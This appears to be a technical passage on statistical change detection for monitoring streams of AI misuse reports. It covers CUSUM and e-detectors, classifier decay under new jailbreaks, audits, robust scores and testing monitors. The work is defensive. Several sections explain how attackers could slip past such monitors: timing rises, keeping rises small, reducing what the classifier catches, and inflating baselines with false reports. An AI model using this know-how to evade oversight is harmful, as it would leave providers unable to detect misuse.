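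Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, explains which measures of detection delay cover such an attacker. In his model, the probability that the change happens at each step may depend on the data so far. Lorden's measure takes the worst case over all rules of this kind. Pollak's allows any date but assumes that the choice of date ignores the data, and Shiryaev's older measure also assumes that the date follows a known distribution. Critics call Lorden's measure too pessimistic, and Moustakides replies that the other two describe a different and narrower problem. He also warns that inserting the change at an arbitrary date in a simulation assumes an attacker who isn't watching, which favours detectors designed for that case. A provider comparing detectors should therefore also simulate rises that begin when the score is at its lowest.

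### When ordinary abuse follows enforcement

The guarantee can fail if ordinary abusers already time their activity around the provider's actions. Reports then depend on earlier reports even before any new attack begins, much as they do when reports trigger further reports.

The best measurements of how attackers react to enforcement come from another kind of abuse. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied websites that charge a few dollars a month for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest of these services. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. A second wave of 13 seizures in May 2023 had little visible effect. More than half of the sites from the first wave came back, typically within a day, although their new domains attracted 80–90%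 fewer visitors than the old ones. The timing of enforcement also depends on the attack rate, because police tend to schedule these operations around Christmas, when more people are gaming and attacks increase.

Suppose a provider closes a large network and reports fall from 20 a day to 14 for six weeks. If the provider measures its baseline in those weeks, the detector bets on a rise from 14 to 21. Once reports return to 20 a day, the logarithm of the score grows by 1.11 a day and the alarm comes after about six days, although misuse is no higher than before the closure.

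A baseline averaged over whole years fails less obviously. With two such six-week dips a year and a yearly average of 20 reports a day, reports must average about 21.5 a day the rest of the time. The expected factor on those days is 2.1, and by the overshoot approximation used earlier, CUSUM's average run length between dips is about 540 days instead of 5,200. If the provider has seen enough takedowns to estimate the pattern, it can let the baseline depend on the time since the last one. Otherwise it can use a baseline of 21.5 throughout, which restores the guarantee but slows detection. The delay after a rise to 30 reports a day grows from 3.2 days to 4.9.

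The provider's response also changes the stream of reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned from each one to strengthen its safeguards, so its filters may differ before and after a large case. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests defining a change in such streams as a change in the conditional distribution given the past. That definition is right here, but the provider still has to work out how enforcement normally affects reports, which is the hard part.

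### Small rises add up to more misuse

The classical formula gives the delay for a detector that bets on exactly the right new rate. Multiplying that delay by the number of extra reports a day gives the total number of extra reports that arrive before the alarm. The table shows this total for an average run length of 1,000 days.

| Extra reports a day | Daily growth of the log score | Delay | Extra reports before the alarm |
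|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 | 3.2 days | 32 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 12 days | 60 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 71 days | 143 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 281 days | 281 |

The smaller the rise, the more misuse takes place before anyone notices. To see why, write d for the number of extra reports a day. The score's daily growth is

D = (20 + d) · log(1 + d/20) − d,

which is close to d²/40 when d is small. Dividing 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, by this growth gives

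delay ≈ 276/d², and total ≈ 276/d.

Halving the rise makes the delay about four times as long, so the total number of extra reports before detection doubles. This is because after t days there are d · t extra reports, while the random variation in the overall count is about √(20t). The number of days needed for the extra reports to stand out from that variation is therefore proportional to 1/d².

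The total also rises as d falls when the approximation is poor. D is zero at d = 0 and its slope increases with d, so the ratio D/d increases with d and the total, 6.9 · d/D, falls. A better detector would not help much, because the lower limit that Xie and colleagues describe applies to every detector with the same run length.

Stricter limits on false alarms delay detection more when the rise is small. Going from one false alarm in 1,000 days to one in 10,000 adds a day and 11 reports for a rise of ten, but 24 days and 48 reports for a rise of two. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that if the change can shrink as the required time between false alarms grows, the delay can grow in proportion to that time rather than to its logarithm.

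### Choosing the smallest rise worth detecting

No detector can cap the total number of extra reports for every possible rise, since 276/d grows without limit as d shrinks. The provider therefore has to choose which rises to detect. A CUSUM that bets on 30 reports a day has a score that tends to shrink when the true rate is 22, so it raises an alarm only after a chance run of high counts. This takes about 280 days and 550 extra reports. A detector that bets on 22 still finds a rise to 30 in about 8 days, after 80 extra reports. In this comparison, betting too high adds about 400 extra reports before the alarm, compared with 48 for betting too low.

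Splitting the stake avoids most of the loss. If the provider averages three e-detectors that bet on 22, 25 and 30 reports per day, the one that bets on the correct rate has to reach 3,000 by itself. Detecting a rise of ten reports per day then takes 3.7 days and 37 extra reports, and detecting a rise of two takes 83 days and 165 extra reports.

Regular reviews help the provider choose the smallest rise worth betting on. Suppose that every 90 days investigators examine the stream thoroughly enough to find any lasting rise. The rise that adds the most reports between reviews is then about 1.8 a day, which the monitor takes about 90 days to detect, for a total of about 160 extra reports. Larger rises set off the alarm sooner, and smaller ones add fewer reports before the review, so the provider gains little by betting on rises below 1.8 a day. With a yearly review, the worst rise is about 0.9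 a day, and the total doubles to about 320. The worst total is roughly √(276 · H), where H is the number of days between reviews.

Such small rises are hard to tell from errors in the baseline. A 30-day baseline has a standard error of 0.82 reports a day, almost half of the 1.8-report rise the provider hopes to detect. If the provider protects the guarantee by raising the baseline to 21.6, a rise of 1.6 or less counts as normal, and waiting longer will not reveal it. A quarterly review therefore provides separate protection. The totals also treat all reports alike, though a provider may care more about two extra reports a day about biological weapons than ten about spam.

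### A flat count with rising misuse

In the examples so far, a given amount of misuse has always produced the same number of reports. In the earlier breakdown of the 20 daily reports, the classifier caught 4 of 5 harmful sessions, and the other 16 reports were false. Suppose abusers change their habits so that the classifier catches only 40% of harmful sessions instead of 80%, while the number of harmful sessions doubles to 10. The classifier still catches 4, so with the same 16 false reports the provider still receives 20 a day. The null hypothesis about reports remains true, so the score behaves as designed but does not reflect the doubling in misuse.

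A flat count of reports is therefore weak evidence that misuse is flat. *Regime-Conditional Verification* makes the same point about a classifier's block rate, because harm that the classifier misses looks like ordinary traffic and doesn't change the number of blocked items.

A partial loss of detection also lengthens the delay. If there are m extra harmful sessions a day and the classifier flags a share q of them, reports rise by q · m a day. The approximation above then gives about 276/(q² · m) extra harmful sessions before the alarm, so halving the share flagged quadruples this total.

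### How detectors age

The *JailbreaksOverTime* data give some idea of how fast the share falls. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining recovered almost all of the loss. Each week the researchers used the current detector to label that week's prompts, added these labels to the training data and trained a new version. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detectors caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining with a human label for every prompt did no better. The method works because universal jailbreaks change slowly enough that last week's detector still labels nearly all of this week's prompts correctly.

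Self-labelling depended on a good first detector. When that detector had only one week of human-labelled data and was retrained monthly, self-labelling caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as never retraining. Retraining on only the half of the data with the detector's least certain predictions, to save money, did slightly worse than not retraining at all.

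These figures come from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to get around it. The figures measure how a detector's performance declines as the popular attack methods change. Attackers who respond to the detector could make it decline faster. The measured decline would hardly matter in the running example, where losing 5% of the 4 correct flags lowers the count by 0.2 a day.

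New kinds of attack are a greater danger. Piet and colleagues tried the retrained detector on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. Suppose a new attack adds 12.5 harmful sessions a day. If the classifier catches 80% of them, reports rise by 10 a day and the alarm comes after about 40 harmful sessions. If it catches 12%, reports rise by only 1.5 a day, and the alarm takes about 126 days and almost 1,600 harmful sessions, even if the test martingale bets on the right rate.

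A second system did better on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 51% and 79%. It tests a prompt's effect and ignores its wording. When a response looks harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and raises a flag if the answers cover at least five types of harm. Its false-positive rate was about 1%, so 40,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 400 false flags. These would swamp a daily count of 20 reports, so the system's output is better suited to analysts who look for new jailbreaks.

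If the provider keeps the old version running so that daily counts stay comparable, it can also track the sessions that only the retrained version flags. An increase in those sessions suggests that attackers have switched to methods the old version doesn't detect.

### Auditing what the classifier passed

The most direct way to find what the classifier misses is to have people, or a slower and more accurate model, examine a random sample of unflagged sessions. Attackers cannot predict which sessions the provider will draw, and the method requires no assumptions about how they behave.

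Audits are slow to detect a rise in missed misuse because misuse is rare. In the example, the classifier misses one harmful session a day at first and six a day after abusers adapt. If the provider audits 1% of sessions, or 400 of 40,000 a day, it finds one missed case every 100 days on average before the change and one every 17 days after it. A score that bets on this change takes about 120 days to raise the alarm.

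The provider can shorten the delay considerably by concentrating its audits on doubtful sessions. Suppose the 800 unflagged sessions with the highest classifier scores contain half of all missed cases. Auditing a random 400 of these finds one case every four days at first and later 1.5 cases per day, which cuts the delay to about five days. But this works only if the classifier still gives the new misuse a fairly high score, and it may not do so for an entirely new attack. The provider should therefore draw part of the sample from all unflagged traffic, even though that part will usually contain no misuse.

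*Regime-Conditional Verification* describes an automated version. Small additional models use the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. A CUSUM then tests for an increase in doubtful verdicts, separately for sessions the classifier passed and sessions it blocked. The researchers added ten categories of harm that were absent from these models' training data, each in ten runs, and all 100 runs raised an alarm. People or a language model then labelled fresh cases to repair the system, which restored its earlier performance within the labelling budget in 79 of the 100 runs. However, the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the time of the alarm, whereas harmful sessions in the running example make up 0.0125%. The added material also did not come from anyone trying to defeat the system.

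### Reports from elsewhere

A change that hides misuse from a classifier may not hide it from victims, other companies or journalists. Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. If the provider averages e-detectors over these sources, as it did over categories of misuse, a rise in outside tips can trigger the alarm even while classifier flags stay flat.

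Outside reports can also help estimate the share of misuse that the classifier flags. Suppose the classifier had already flagged 8 of 10 accounts named in outside tips last quarter, but only 4 of 10 this quarter. If the true share were still 80%, the probability of four or fewer would be about 0.6%, so a fall like this is a good reason to examine the classifier. The estimate may not hold for less visible misuse, because tips mostly concern misuse with visible effects.

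Other companies see parts of an operation that the provider cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. A provider whose reports fall after a wave of bans may therefore have driven the activity to a competitor. Vu and colleagues had the same problem and compared attack records from two academic projects, a security company and the attack services' own published figures. All four sources indicated a short-lived effect, and their agreement is more convincing than any one source alone.

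Sources that share information are less independent than they look. If one company's tip leads three others to search their logs, the four sets of reports have a common cause, and the score for each source needs to account for that dependence.

### False reports

Anyone who can report misuse can file false reports, and ten a day would set off the alarm in about three days. The alarm would correctly show that reports had increased, but staff would lose time investigating it.

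False reports do longer-lasting damage if they enter the data the provider uses to estimate its baseline. Suppose they raise the estimate from 20 to 24 reports a day and then stop. The detector then bets on a rise from 24 to 36, and after a real rise to 30 the logarithm of its score grows by only 0.16 a day. A standard approximation for CUSUM gives a detection delay of about 15 days, compared with about four with the correct baseline.

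The provider can remove this route by freezing the baseline and changing it only on set dates, after checking the reports used to set it. But a frozen baseline goes out of date, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when inputs adapt. The provider therefore still has to review the baseline regularly, even if it freezes a rate per session instead of a daily count.

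The provider can also limit how many complaints it counts. If 17 of the 20 daily reports come from classifiers and 3 from complaints, it could count at most 5 complaints a day and set the baseline at 22. The Poisson factor for a rise from 22 to 30 is then valid whatever the complainants do, as long as the classifier reports are Poisson with mean 17 given the history. Detecting ten extra classifier flags a day takes about five and a half days. Someone still needs to read the complaints above the limit, since a flood of genuine complaints is important in itself.

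### Scores that tolerate corrupted days

Some corruption will get past such limits. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) points out that an adversary who controls part of the data may fake a change or cancel out a real one, and that detection may be impossible once half of the data are corrupt. If less than half is corrupt, the provider can use a score that no single day can dominate.

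Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, build one from the ordinary likelihood ratio L(x). They replace values below a lower limit c′ by c′ and values above an upper limit c″ by c″. The factor is

L_ε(x) = [L(x), kept between c′ and c″] ÷ [E₀ + ε · (c″ − c′)],

where E₀ is the expected value of the numerator on clean data and ε is the share of corruption the score has to tolerate. Corrupting a share ε of the probability can raise the expected value of a quantity between c′ and c″ by at most ε · (c″ − c′). The denominator already includes this amount, so the expected factor is at most 1. The argument applies each day given the history, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary looks at all past data before deciding how to corrupt the next count.

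In the running example, ε = 1% means that each day there is at most a 1% chance that the count comes from a distribution other than the assumed Poisson. The limits are then 0.059 and 21.3, so all counts of 33 or more have the same effect. The table shows how much the limits weaken detection, calculated with the classical formula for clean Poisson counts after a rise to 30.

| Corruption tolerated (ε) | Largest factor for one day | Delay |
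|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | 3.2 days |
| 1% | 21 | 4.2 days |
| 5% | 6.9 | 5.9 days |
| 10% | 3.9 | 8.0 days |

With ε at 1%, a backlog of 500 complaints multiplies the score by 21, which is not enough to trigger an alarm if the score was low the day before. This protection delays detection by about one day. Saha and Ramdas prove that the growth rate approaches its usual value as ε goes to zero.

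The protection works better against occasional bad days than against false reports that arrive every day. A single false report every day shifts the whole distribution of the count by 0.089 in total variation distance. The provider would need ε of about 9% to cover it, which would more than double the delay. Raising the baseline from 20 to 21 covers the same false report and adds only about one day of delay.

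Tolerating corruption also makes small rises undetectable. Saha and Ramdas require ε to be less than half the total variation distance between the counts before and after the change. For a rise from 20 to 30, ε can be up to 34%, but for a rise from 20 to 22 it can be only about 9%. Above that limit, corrupted normal counts and corrupted raised counts can look the same. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that when the mean before the change is unknown, no method can reliably detect a change that is small relative to ε, however long it waits. The minimum delay in detecting even a very large change grows with ε, because an extreme observation might be corrupt.

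A provider that does not trust the Poisson model can get this protection with weaker assumptions. In *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) construct scores that need only upper limits on the spread of the clean data, such as its variance, and on the share of data that is corrupted. Shin and colleagues point out that such scores can be used directly in an e-detector.

All these methods require the provider to choose ε in advance, but the provider cannot tell from the daily counts whether the true share of corrupted reports has exceeded it. Investigators have to estimate that share by checking a random sample of reports, including some from quiet days.

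## Checking a monitor and acting on its alarms

### Testing the complete system

Wrong assumptions about the reports or mistakes in the software can cause a monitor to raise false alarms. The provider can test for both before relying on the monitor. The test should cover the complete system, including the steps that group reports, estimate the baseline and reset the score, because an error in any of them can cause false alarms even when the betting formula is correct.

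The provider should first write down the null hypothesis, for example that, given everything in the logs at midnight, the next day's reports will average at most 0.0005 per session, with a variance of at most twice the mean. It should also record what counts as one report and how many false alarms it will accept. If it makes these choices after the test, analysts can redefine "normal" to remove alarms they don't want.

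The provider can then replay past periods that investigators judged to be quiet, giving the monitor only the information available on each day. A year-long replay without alarms is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a monitor that averages one every 122 days still has about a 5% chance of raising none in a year. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms average at least 1,000 days apart, the provider would need about 3,000 quiet days without an alarm, or more than eight years of data.

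Several alarms in a quiet year are more informative than one. Ramdas extends the run-length guarantee to monitors that restart after each alarm. If the expected number of false alarms is at most one per 1,000 days, no matter when the observer stops watching, the chance of three or more in a year is at most 12%. For an e-detector that resets to zero and satisfies its null hypothesis every morning, the chance is below 5%, because each new alarm has at most a 36.5% chance of coming within a year of the last. Three alarms would therefore suggest that the null hypothesis was false or the software was faulty.

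### Why past periods cannot be certified

Nobody can be sure that a past period contained no rise in misuse. The classifier may have missed one, or investigators may not have looked. The UK Health Security Agency had the same difficulty with a system that issued daily alerts about COVID-19 in 316 local areas. In *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) could not estimate how many real increases the system caught, or how quickly, because they did not know when and where the increases had occurred. Instead, they measured how far its forecasts were from the reported counts.

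Choosing periods because their counts were low also makes the baseline too low and the replay understate false alarms. The earlier stream alternates between quiet spells of 15 reports a day and busy spells of 40. If investigators label only the quiet spells as normal, the provider will set its baseline at 15 instead of 20, and the replay will leave out the busy spells that cause false alarms. It is better to select periods before running the monitor, using evidence other than the counts, such as audits of unflagged traffic.

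Disease surveillance often keeps periods that may contain outbreaks in the baseline but gives them less weight. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a method that leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of the baseline, in case an outbreak has already begun, and gives less weight to earlier weeks with unusually high counts. This helps if those high counts came from outbreaks, but if they were ordinary bursts, the method underestimates how much counts normally vary.

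### Simulations with and without a change

In simulated data, the provider knows whether anything has changed. It should first simulate independent Poisson counts with no change, for which theory gives the approximate number of false alarms. In the running example, a CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 should raise about 190 false alarms in a million simulated days. If it raises 900, the monitor still meets the provider's target of at most 1,000, but the software probably contains a mistake.

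The next simulations should resemble real reports, with weekly cycles, delays, clusters and busy spells that last as long as those in the provider's records. The earlier examples suggest that the same CUSUM may then raise alarms far more often. These simulations are a form of the null-calibration control that Han and Qu recommend.

Each simulated stream should last as long as the provider plans to run the monitor, which is far longer than Leong's 500 prompts. With 1,000 streams of 1,000 days each, a monitor exactly on target raises about 1,000 alarms, give or take 3%. The provider should also check when the alarms occur, because a monitor with a long average run length can still have a high risk of early false alarms.

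The provider measures detection delay by adding rises of known size to the data. Colón-González, Lake and colleagues did this for England's daily monitoring of symptoms in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (2018). They simulated outbreaks of influenza and of cryptosporidiosis, a waterborne infection, and estimated how many patients would seek care and appear in the data. They added these cases to 100 simulated baselines, starting outbreaks on every other day of the year, and recorded whether and when the system raised an alarm. The system consistently detected influenza pandemics but was unlikely to detect cryptosporidiosis outbreaks with fewer than 1,000 people ill. They generated the baselines with the same regression model that set the alarm thresholds, so the test could not reveal errors in that model.

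A provider monitoring misuse can follow the same steps. It might simulate 12.5 extra harmful sessions a day, assume that the classifier flags 80% of them, and add the resulting 10 daily reports to real counts from different weeks. It should test gradual rises as well as sudden ones, and report both the average detection delay and the share of rises that the monitor fails to detect within a month.

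### Simpler rules

The same tests can show whether a test martingale is worth the effort. Comparing it with other alarm rules is fair only if they all raise false alarms at about the same rate. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* ensured this by running six algorithms on data without added outbreaks and setting each threshold to give one alert in 100 days.

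The table compares three rules for the running example with independent Poisson counts. The third rule averages three Shiryaev–Roberts sums with bets on 22, 25 and 30 reports a day. Its delays come from the classical formula, which somewhat understates the delay for the larger rise.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Delay after a rise to 30 | Delay after a rise to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 36 reports in a day | one in 1,240 days | 6.4 days | about 270 days |
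| At least 171 reports in a calendar week | one in about 1,150 days | about 6.6 days | about 75 days |
| Average of three e-detectors reaches 1,000 | at most one in 1,000 days | 3.7 days | 83 days |

The e-detector finds the larger rise sooner, but the weekly total does as well on the smaller one and is much easier to explain. Both simple rules depend on the Poisson model. With a daily variance of 40, the weekly rule raises a false alarm about once every 180 days. An e-detector that uses a Poisson factor fails in the same way. Its advantage is that the provider can replace that factor with one that needs weaker assumptions and keep the guarantee.

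A provider that knows in advance when it will look at the data may do better without an anytime-valid test. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a group sequential design, which sets limits for a fixed schedule of looks, can be more powerful than a single threshold that covers all possible times. Such a design could suit the trial release of a new model with four planned reviews, but not monitoring without an end date.

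### Thresholds for single outputs and agent runs

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) compare sequential tests with calibrated thresholds on a different AI monitoring task, testing whether an agent's current run will fail. A second model, the verifier, scores every step, and E-valuator estimates how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If this likelihood ratio were exact, it would be a test martingale and the usual threshold of 1/α would apply. Because it is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues record its highest value in each of a set of successful runs and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed.

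They tested the method on six datasets with three agents. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, they allowed false alarms in 40% of successful runs, far more than a misuse team would accept.

| Method on HotpotQA | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

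E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier. On a dataset of mathematics problems, with a 30% limit on false alarms, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

A second study, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to sequential tests. It compared two versions of E-valuator with a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's safety score drops below a fixed threshold, chosen using past labelled outputs. The test data were mathematical solutions from two language models, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single exchanges with harmful content.

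The simple threshold was competitive in all of these tests and raised its correct alarms earlier. On the mathematical solutions, it flagged errors about halfway through. The delay is measured only on errors that a monitor catches, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower. The verifier mattered more than the statistical method. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitors caught almost all harmful exchanges, but with a general verifier they caught fewer than 80% of harmful conversations.

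The E-valuator version with the 1/α threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two language models when the limit was 5% or 10%. The other version, which uses a calibrated threshold, stayed within its limits. Estimating the likelihood ratio can push the false-alarm rate above the bound from Ville's inequality, just as estimating the baseline can.

Both studies monitor single outputs or agent runs, not a stream of reports. A developer can calibrate such a monitor on hundreds of separate runs, each labeled as successful or not. Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure needs at least 59 successful runs to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to limit them to 0.1%. For a report stream, each "run" would be an entire monitoring period without a change. A provider has only one history, so it must rely on assumptions or simulations. The calibration data must also be exchangeable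 with the new data, which is unlikely when traffic grows and attackers adapt.

### Methods from disease surveillance

Disease reports to public-health agencies are a closer equivalent to misuse reports. In 1996, Farrington and colleagues introduced a method for weekly counts of disease reports received by a British surveillance centre. According to *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, they chose a regression that allows for overdispersion, which is common in such data.

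The version that Simms and colleagues describe fits its model to the past five years of weekly counts. It estimates a long-term trend, a seasonal pattern and the ratio of the variance to the mean, then calculates an upper limit that the current week should exceed with a probability of only 0.5%. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* describes how agencies use the results. A disease's exceedance score is

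X = (observed count − expected count) / (upper limit − expected count),

and diseases with a score of at least 1 go on a ranked list for closer investigation.

Even simple rules should use a distribution suited to counts. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) examines a rule that raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above its mean. The false-alarm probability would be 0.135% for a normal distribution, but it is 0.681% for a Poisson count with a mean of 7.1. With the running example's mean of 20, it is about 0.27%, or about one false alarm a year.

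The most useful test of these methods is *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017), which ran 21 methods on 231,000 simulated series with different trends, seasonal patterns and amounts of overdispersion. An improved version of Farrington's method raised false alarms in 1.0% of weeks, twice the intended rate, and detected 43.3% of outbreaks. A Poisson control chart raised false alarms in 15.5% of weeks, and its negative binomial counterpart in 4.3%. A standard CUSUM with the software's default settings raised them in 44% of weeks, which is a good reason to test default settings before using them. The provider's limit of one false alarm in 1,000 days corresponds to about 0.7% of weeks. Lasting rises in misuse might be easier to detect than these simulated outbreaks, which died away.

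Farrington's method controls the false-alarm probability of each week separately. If its model is right, a single stream has about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm in three years, and the method does not bound that chance over unlimited time. Like the fixed daily threshold, it does not add up evidence from one week to the next. However, it handles seasons and overdispersion more realistically than the Poisson model of the running example. A provider could use a similar regression to produce the daily forecasts that a test martingale bets against.

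### What an alarm establishes

An alarm is evidence against the null hypothesis the provider specified. It does not prove that misuse has increased, because a change in traffic, counting rules or dependence between reports can also make that hypothesis false. A score of 1,000 also does not mean the odds of a real rise are 1,000 to 1.

Those odds depend on how common real rises are. Suppose the monitor averages one false alarm in 1,000 days and catches every real rise. If real rises occur twice in 1,000 days, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If they occur once in five years, about a third are. Colón-González and colleagues report that only about 0.8% of statistical alarms in England's symptom monitoring led to public-health action. Some of the other alarms may have been real increases too minor to need a response.

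Investigators should first estimate when the rise started, so they can compare the date with the provider's record of changes. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum gives a first guess, and *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) provides a method for calculating a set of possible dates after an alarm. If the alarm was not false, the set contains the true date with a probability that investigators choose in advance.

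### An order for the checks

Investigators should check traffic first because the figures are usually available. They should look at the mix of sessions as well as the total, since dividing reports by total traffic can cause a false alarm when the mix changes. Simms and colleagues' COVID-19 system originally adjusted cases for the number of tests. In March 2021, schoolchildren in England began regular testing, which raised the number of tests and lowered the share that were positive. When testing fell about a week later, the share rose again and more areas received a red rating. The researchers removed the adjustment.

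The same could happen after a promotion that brings a provider 40,000 extra sessions a day, almost all harmless and unflagged. If the provider recalculates its baseline during the promotion, the expected rate of reports per session halves. When traffic returns to normal, the expected count is 10 reports a day, but the usual 20 arrive and the monitor raises an alarm within about three days.

Investigators next check whether the classifier or the reporting rules have changed. If the classifier has changed, they can run the old version on recent sessions. They can also read a sample of reports to see how many are correct. In the running example, 4 of the usual 20 daily reports are correct. If the total rises to 30, about 14 are correct if the cause is more misuse, but only 4 if the classifier has merely become too sensitive. In a sample of 60 reports, investigators would expect to find 28 correct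 ones in the first case and 8 in the second.

The third check is for duplicates, such as a complaint and a flag about the same conversation, and for a backlog that arrived in one day. Investigators can then look for a single campaign by grouping reports by account, prompt, payment details and timing. Suppose there were 31, 33 and 30 reports on three days, and one network of accounts produced 11, 13 and 9 of them. The remaining counts are 20, 20 and 21, so the network explains the rise. Investigators can recalculate the score without the network to describe the data, but this is not a valid test because they chose what to remove after seeing the reports.

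If the rise remains after these checks and appears across unrelated accounts, a wider increase in misuse is the most likely explanation. If a new jailbreak caused the increase, many of the reports would contain similar wording. Investigators still need to establish how serious the misuse is.

### Matching the response to the cost of error

A provider can respond differently as the same score crosses different thresholds. The table uses the Shiryaev–Roberts sum for a bet on 30 reports a day, and the classical formula for the delay.

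| Threshold | False alarms at most once in | Delay after a rise to 30 | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 days | 2.1 days | An analyst checks traffic and recent changes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 days | 3.2 days | Investigators read reports and look for a campaign |
| 10,000 | 10,000 days | 4.3 days | The provider temporarily tightens filters for all users |

The provider must keep updating the score after it crosses a lower threshold, or it could never reach the highest one. The extra day at each stage is a minor drawback when the response would inconvenience many harmless users, but a provider worried about a biological weapon may decide not to wait. The higher thresholds help only if the null hypothesis allows for any serial dependence in normal reports.

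An alarm about the total count is never enough reason to ban a particular account, so investigators need evidence from the account itself. A person should also approve changes to the filters, because Han and Qu's automatic response to alarms sometimes made their system much worse.

### Restarting after a response

Bans and filters change the stream of reports being monitored. Suppose a wave of bans reduces reports from 20 a day to 14, and a new jailbreak then raises them to 24. For a detector with a baseline of 20 that bets on 30, this is only slightly above normal, so its score tends to shrink. If the provider lowers the baseline to 14 straight after the bans, it will catch the jailbreak sooner, but it risks the false alarm described earlier when the usual abusers return. The provider can run both detectors for a while and average their scores, but the average no longer protects against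 false alarms caused by reports returning to their usual level.

A new filter can reduce reports by blocking requests before they reach the classifier. To avoid mistaking this for a drop in misuse, the provider can count blocked attempts as reports or run the old classifier on all requests in the background, as it would after any other classifier change.

Resetting the score to zero preserves the false-alarm guarantee, but changing the baseline may break it. After a false alarm with no identifiable cause, the provider should therefore reset the score and keep the baseline. If the cause was a permanent change in how reports are counted, it should reset the score and set a new baseline from data collected under the new rules. If misuse has really risen and remains high, investigators should keep the case open. Resetting the score with the old baseline will produce another alarm within days,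 which will show little more than that reports are still high.

The provider should not raise the baseline just to stop these alarms. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) studies monitors that adjust their own thresholds to keep the share of alarms constant. These monitors control the false-alarm rate even when the data shift, but they can adapt to a gradual change without raising an alarm, as a rolling baseline can. A provider that retunes its monitor after each unwelcome alarm would get the same result by hand. The provider should record a reason and a review date for any new baseline.

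### Use on real misuse reports

Apparently no one has published a test of an e-detector or test martingale on a provider's own stream of misuse reports, though a company could be using one without having said so. Research on misuse monitoring mostly evaluates single interactions. Alfano and colleagues included data from a deployed system but scored each session separately, and Pramod and colleagues measured whether a monitor flags a conversation after the agent's first harmful step but before the attack is complete.

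Qian, Cui and colleagues ran the closest published experiment in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026). They built streams of jailbreak prompts from two public benchmarks and tested whether a monitor could detect a switch to an unfamiliar attack method. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, with the switch after the first 500. The null hypothesis was that one of the known methods had produced the current prompts, so a switch between two known methods did not count as a change.

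A Shiryaev–Roberts detector that used the whole history caught 64.8% of the switches to a new method, while a detector that used only the latest 12 prompts caught 45.8%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. Limiting the Shiryaev–Roberts detector to 10 prompts reduced its detection rate to 37.7%, so the older evidence was useful. The disadvantage of keeping it is that evidence from before a switch can affect later decisions.

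Qian and colleagues also estimated how many more attacks would be stopped by acting on the alarm. In a replay of stored streams, an existing filter stopped 39.7% of attacks that had originally succeeded. Sending every prompt after a Shiryaev–Roberts alarm to stricter review raised this to 49.7%, assuming that the review always prevented the harmful answer. The extra review covered 10.9% of the prompts in streams with a new attack method. Every prompt in the experiment was an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often such a monitor would send harmless users' prompts to review.
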